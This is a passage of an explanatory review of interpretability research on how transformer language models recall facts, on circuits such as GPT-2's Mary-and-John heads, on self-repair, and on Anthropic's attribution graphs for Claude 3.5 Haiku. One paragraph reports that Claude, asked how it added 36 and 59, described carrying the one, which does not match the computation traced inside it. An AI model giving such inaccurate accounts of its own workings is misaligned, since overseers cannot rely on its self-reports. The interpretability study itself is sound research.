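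The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and only briefly checked other models. It also measured only direct effects on the output, so it would not count an MLP's role in helping an attention head find the right fact. The comparison excludes the MLPs at the subject's position, which do the enriching.

### MLP neurons that adjust confidence

Promoting a whole category of words is different from storing a fact, and other MLP neurons hardly promote any word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines a group of last-layer neurons called entropy neurons, which change how confident a prediction is but mostly don't change the top word.

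Entropy neurons work like the fourth component in the Poland example, which made the model less certain by lengthening the vector before the final normalisation. In the smallest GPT-2, they write almost exclusively to about a dozen of the vector's 768 directions that the unembedding barely uses.

To confirm that the effect comes from normalisation, the researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average output and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test while holding the scale of the final normalisation constant. This made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons. Chughtai and colleagues' method of crediting components would therefore largely miss such neurons.

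Entropy neurons appeared in models from five families, with up to 7 billion parameters. When a passage in the prompt begins to repeat, these neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss from confident wrong predictions. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift the prediction towards or away from each word's overall frequency.

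MLPs also help to join word pieces into names and to suppress unlikely words, so GPT-3's 116 billion MLP parameters can't all count as storage for facts. The researchers don't estimate what share of an MLP does this work, and it may be small.

### Newer models and a separate memory

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on newer families, using 17 models in all and 100 facts for each test. The Llama models resembled GPT-2, with strong effects in the early MLPs. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, attention in the earliest layers had the strongest effects at the subject's last token.

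Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store factual associations in early attention, but their evidence is mixed. Cutting those attention layers out of the restored run barely reduced the effect, whereas cutting the early MLPs in GPT-2 and Llama reduced it substantially. They attribute this difference to the cutting method. Attention again mattered more than the MLPs in a cruder test that set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero.

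Early attention could also matter because it assembles the name. When noise is added to the whole subject, restoring attention's output at "le" brings back clean information about "Space" and "Need", and removing that output would leave the name incomplete. GPT-2 has to assemble names too, so this alone can't explain why Qwen is different. The four models in the main comparison have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they differ in training as well as design.

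*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports that recall in the larger Qwen2.5-7B could depend on a single early MLP neuron that recognises the entity. Recall in Qwen may therefore require both early attention to assemble the name and an early MLP to recognise it.

Some designers now give the model a separate place for lookups. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a DeepSeek design that adds a large table of learned vectors to a transformer. The transformer's layers still contain attention and feed-forward steps. DeepSeek derived one version, Engram-27B, from an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model to allow a fair comparison. Engram-40B keeps the same backbone and computing budget as Engram-27B but enlarges the table to 18.5 billion of its 39.5 billion parameters. The extra entries need not add arithmetic because each lookup reads only a few of them.

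Almost half of Engram-40B's parameters are thus outside attention and the MLPs. Counting parameters can't establish what training stores in the table or in GPT-3's MLPs. But a diagram of a model like Engram-40B would need a third kind of box, and you couldn't argue that its MLPs must hold the knowledge because they have most of the parameters.

### Earlier positions, not earlier words

The claim that attention gathers context needs only a small change of wording. Attention retrieves information from earlier positions, and that information can include more than the words there. "Apple" doesn't occur in "Beats Music is owned by", yet an attention head can deliver it, because by then the vector at "Music" contains information from the model's weights. The head itself may also supply part of the association between Beats Music and Apple.

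The claim that MLPs hold knowledge holds best at the subject's last token. There, in GPT-2, GPT-J and apparently Llama, early and middle MLPs add most of what the model recalls about the subject. At the last position of the prompt, the roles are often closer to the reverse, with attention bringing in the specific answer and MLPs promoting the general category. Lee and Trott's example of stored knowledge, the MLPs that turn "Poland" into "Warsaw", comes from that last position, where this kind of MLP recall is real but less typical.

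## Public retellings of traced circuits

Lee and Trott's Mary and John example comes from a traced model, unlike the notes about "bank" or the Michael Jordan neuron. GPT-2 receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". In their account, nine attention heads work in sequence. Two Duplicate Token Heads mark the second "John" as a repeat, four Subject Inhibition Heads use that mark to keep later heads from copying "John", and three Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the last position.

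The attention heads in the retelling exist, and their order is right. But the original research describes 26 heads, and the retelling omits some of them. Some of the omitted heads do things readers wouldn't expect, such as lowering the score of the right answer.

### Nine heads out of 26

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change spread only along a chosen path while all other heads kept their normal outputs. This distinguishes heads that contribute to the answer directly from heads that influence it through another head.

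The score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

| Group | Heads | Layers (from 0) | Role | In the retelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before | 2 of 3 |
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | Record which token came just before | No |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Detect the repeat by another route | No |
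| Subject inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Yes |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Copy "Mary" to the output | Yes |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of "Mary" | No |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing | No |

The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* puts the number of attention heads in the circuit at 28. The main groups of heads sit at successive depths, so explaining this circuit from the bottom of the model to the top works unusually well.

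The Subject Inhibition Heads read from the second "John" but write at the last position, "to", where they change what the name movers attend to. Lee and Trott get this one step wrong, saying that the heads marked the vector for the second "John".

The information they write there is also mostly about the repeated name's position. Wang and colleagues separated the name from its position by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name information lowered the score from 3.55 to 1.77, but reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

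In Lee and Trott's interpretation, GPT-2 uses these heads to recognise that it would be nonsense for John to give the drink to himself. A different test, by Wang and colleagues, suggests that GPT-2 simply relies on which name has been repeated, whether or not the resulting sentence makes sense. They repeated the recipient's name as well as the giver's, for example by adding "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives away a bottle of milk. "Mary" is still the sensible answer, but the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the figure was 0.4%.

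The researchers also tested a simplified circuit with 13 heads and no negative or backup heads, which is close to the retelling. On ordinary sentences, it came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, while the full 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. A short account can therefore reproduce the behaviour very well and still leave out much of the mechanism. The omission showed only when the researchers removed whole groups of heads, and the small circuit did much worse than the real model with the same heads missing.

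The 26 heads are also only part of the mechanism. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 points. The study also left the MLPs largely unexplored, although the model couldn't do the task without those above the first layer. Lee and Trott acknowledge such gaps and say researchers are still far from a comprehensive explanation of how the model predicts this one word.

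### Heads that lower the right answer

The two negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower that name's score. Wang and colleagues guessed that this might help the model hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined the stronger of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found a more general behavior.

Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components of GPT-2 tend to predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression. In the Mary sentence, the word that earlier heads have copied is the right one, so suppression lowers its score, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

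To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything the head does except attending to tokens the model already predicts and lowering those tokens' scores. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This is an unusually complete explanation of a language model component, though the researchers don't explain precisely when the suppression occurs or how strong it is. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

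Removing such a head raises the score of the answer, "Mary", so a diagram in which every arrow adds evidence for the answer cannot represent the head's effect. A reader who judged components only by whether they help with this sentence would call the head a defect.

### Backups and counterweights

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail the task when they removed all three name movers, but its score fell by only 5%. In what researchers call self-repair, eight other heads supplied much of the answer, and the negative heads suppressed it less.

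An invented example shows how a head can compensate by doing less. Suppose the name movers add 4 to the lead of "Mary" over "John", the negative heads subtract 2, and everything else adds 1, for a total of 3. If the other heads stayed the same, removing the name movers would drop the lead to −1. But the negative heads respond to a strong prediction of "Mary", which is now gone. If they subtract nothing, the lead is 1, and the model still answers "Mary". The ablation lowers the lead by only 2, so it understates the name movers' contribution of 4.

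McDougall and colleagues estimated that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this circuit. By contrast, the backup heads raise a name's score, and they attend to it less when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are gone.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, had taught GPT-2 to cope with damage. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In one example, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Several late MLPs that had been pushing the top token down also pushed less, but the compensation was only partial.

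Each head applies the same weights to whatever vector it receives, so a "backup" head's output changes because the vector has changed. Nothing in a forward pass checks for faults, although the word "backup" suggests a spare part that switches on when the model detects one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by removing a signal gradually. They had four open models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then turned down the true-or-false signal in those neurons and measured how much later components supported the right verdict. Most followed a straight line:

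E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the signal is reversed. A component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, so it opposes the right verdict. When λ is 0, it contributes +1. The same rule produces both numbers, even though the change makes the component look like a backup that turns on when the signal is lost.

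Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, whereas a component that switches on only after damage would stay flat and then rise at some threshold. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2's Mary circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence that much self-repair is opposition that was already present and weakens, but not that all of it is, since three heads didn't fit and the newer models were tested on only one task.

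Other recent results suggest that the backup response is specific to the missing signal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed a circuit's three main heads and compared this with removing random sets of three heads that did similar damage. Only removing the circuit's heads brought out the known backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression almost disappeared. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups didn't reproduce the response, so the backups must also depend on indirect routes.

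Subtraction is common in undamaged models as well. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write during ordinary forward passes. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer just below it had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so for two contributions of equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such reversal on average.

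The tendency of layers to correct the output of the layer before them emerged during pretraining, and interventions showed that a layer corrects more when the previous layer writes more. Patrawala and colleagues describe this as one layer proposing features and the next rejecting some of them. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the negative heads in the Mary circuit are not an example of it.

### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

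In March 2025, Anthropic published *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an article for general readers about research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiments, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The article compares the method to a microscope, which leaves out an important step. The researchers build a substitute for part of the model and trace that instead of Claude's own neurons.

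1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards it for matching the real MLP outputs with few active features. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They put these features in place of the MLPs. The result is called a replacement model. It is an imperfect copy: in tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of prompts.
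3. For one particular prompt, they correct the copy. They run the original model, fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values it used, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The copy now gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. They delete the weakest nodes and connections, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

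Fixing the attention weights and scales makes step 4 simple, since every connection between two features is now linear:

contribution of s to t = a(s) · w(s→t)

a(s) is how active the source feature is, and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct routes from s to t on that prompt. These contributions add up to the input of feature t, apart from a constant. The graph that results has tokens at the bottom, possible next tokens at the top, and features and error terms in between.

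Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The exact match in step 3 doesn't confirm it, because the error terms guarantee a match no matter how poorly the features approximate the MLPs. The researchers therefore test the graph by suppressing or strengthening its features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The words "capital" and "state" activate features that promote the name of some capital. Together, these features and the Texas features activate features that promote "Austin".

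To test this, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople", although features for places outside the United States sometimes had to be applied more strongly. When the researchers suppressed the features for "capital" instead, the model tended to answer "Texas".

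Anthropic's article reports the California swap and concludes that Claude combines independent facts instead of repeating a memorised answer. The paper reports that the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", which bypasses Texas, but the article doesn't mention it.

Both routes can contribute to the same answer. In an invented example, the Texas features add 5 to the score of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. If a swap removes the 5 and adds 5 to "Sacramento", the model answers "Sacramento", which leads 5 to 2 even though the shortcut is still in place. The experiment shows that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step, but it doesn't rule out a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, so "instead of" in the public version should be "as well as".

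The arrows also don't correspond to single layers, because the features in each group come from several layers. A cross-layer transcoder is designed to represent a chain of similar steps across many layers as one feature, which makes graphs easier to read but can hide work that the layers share. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that their results favour transcoders that span neighbouring layers. If so, a graph may show only the net result where one layer added something and the next partly removed it.

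### Two routes to 95

For 36 + 59, the article describes two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit.

The companion paper gives more detail. In the rough path, some features respond to a number near 36 or near 60, and lead to features for a sum of around 92. In the other path, features respond to exact last digits. One is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and promotes sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but if the rough path narrows the answer to, say, 88 to 97, the only possible sum ending in 5 is 95.

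The two paths suit a forward pass better than the method taught in school because they can do much of their work in the same layers, whereas a person carrying the one must finish the units before the tens. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. That description is expected from a model trained on human explanations of arithmetic, and it is not evidence of how Claude did the calculation.

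The article presents these paths as a strategy for addition, but some of the features have wider uses. The paper reports that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year in a journal citation, which it could calculate from the volume number and the year the journal began. A label such as "adds 6 and 9" is accurate for these cases, but a reader of the article would probably assume the feature works only on explicit addition problems.

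### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The public article says that, even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needs several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. It omits the one-in-four figure, which would help readers more in judging how far to generalise from the Dallas example.

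Error terms are a second gap because they have outgoing connections but no incoming ones. A graph may show that an error term affected the answer, but not what produced the error term. If much of the influence on "Austin" passed through error terms, the chain from Dallas to Texas would be only the part of the explanation that can be interpreted.

Compared with the Mary circuit, the largest omission in these graphs is why heads attend where they do. The method fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show that information travelled from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". In the Mary circuit, most of the explanation is about why the name movers attend to one name and not the other. A graph of this kind would show "Mary" reaching the output but omit how the inhibition heads influence which name the name movers attend to.

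Anthropic addressed part of this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). When the query and key behind an attention score are each written as a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. Researchers can then ask which property at the end of the prompt matched which property at "Dallas".

Outsiders have been able to test the method since May 2025, when Anthropic's research fellows released software for building graphs on small open models such as Gemma 2 2B. The Dallas prompt is one of the software's tutorial examples. Outsiders still can't check the original graphs, because Haiku's weights are closed.

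A more basic worry is whether the substitute computes its outputs the way the model does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, gives an example with a small network that computes absolute values. If one input occurs very often in training, a transcoder may devote a feature to that input alone, although the network processes it like any other number, so the outputs match but the explanation is wrong. In a language model, a transcoder could similarly show a memorised answer where the model calculates one, which is why interventions on the original model are the main evidence. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

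### Whether the hops use successive layers

The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin suggests a simple picture in which a model answers the first half of a question in its lower layers and the second half in its higher layers. Researchers disagree about how often models work this way.

The order matters because information moves only upwards within a forward pass. If a model identifies Texas at layer 30 but the weights that link Texas to Austin are in layer 20, it can't use them until it produces another token. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this problem in open models. When models were asked for the spouse of a song's performer, the performer tended to become readable in early layers, at the end of the phrase describing that person. The second step, finding the spouse, took place in later layers at the last position. When models failed, the first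 step often seemed to finish too late.

To test this, the researchers copied a state from a higher layer into a lower one and let the model continue from there, which gave it another chance to use the layers in between. In up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer. This supports the idea that depth was the obstacle, but some successes may be luck, as in the searches for better layer sequences.

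*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results for Llama 2. The researchers tested whether describing an entity indirectly made it easier to read from the middle layers, and whether strengthening that entity's representation brought the model's answer to the two-hop question closer to its answer to the direct question. The evidence for the first step was substantial and grew with model size, while the evidence for the second was moderate and did not grow. For some types of question, though, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps.

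Behavioural studies don't have to interpret internal states, but they do have to rule out shortcuts. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model could learn to associate them without using Texas. A second study by Yang and several of the same colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), excluded questions whose first and last items were likely to have appeared together in training. The best models combined facts they knew separately about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

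This is good evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, and that success depends heavily on the kind of fact. It doesn't show which layers combine them. The prompt about Dallas may also be an easy case, since the place it leaves unstated is well known.

Training on invented facts controls most tightly for shortcuts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models pairs of made-up facts in separate documents, then asked questions that required both. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), the models did no better than chance unless they could write out the intermediate step. A revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), reported that models could combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned. The failure may therefore come from how fine-tuning stores new facts, and it doesn't show that models can't combine facts that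 appeared in many contexts in their training data.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) offers a possible explanation from small transformers trained from scratch. After very long training, these models learned to carry out the first reasoning step in lower layers and the second in higher ones. They still failed when the second step required a fact they had never used for that step in training, apparently because the higher layers held no copy of it. A large model trained on a fact in many kinds of sentence may have stored it at several depths, while a fact learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be stored at the wrong depth.

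In the concept swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This is more direct evidence about the order of the two steps than the depth scores of Csordás and colleagues, which didn't rise with the number of hops and can't establish the order.

Both sets of results are consistent with a model that retrieves "Texas" before it produces "Austin", with several layers contributing to each step and a direct association helping on familiar questions. They contradict animations in which one layer lights up with "Texas" and the next with "Austin".
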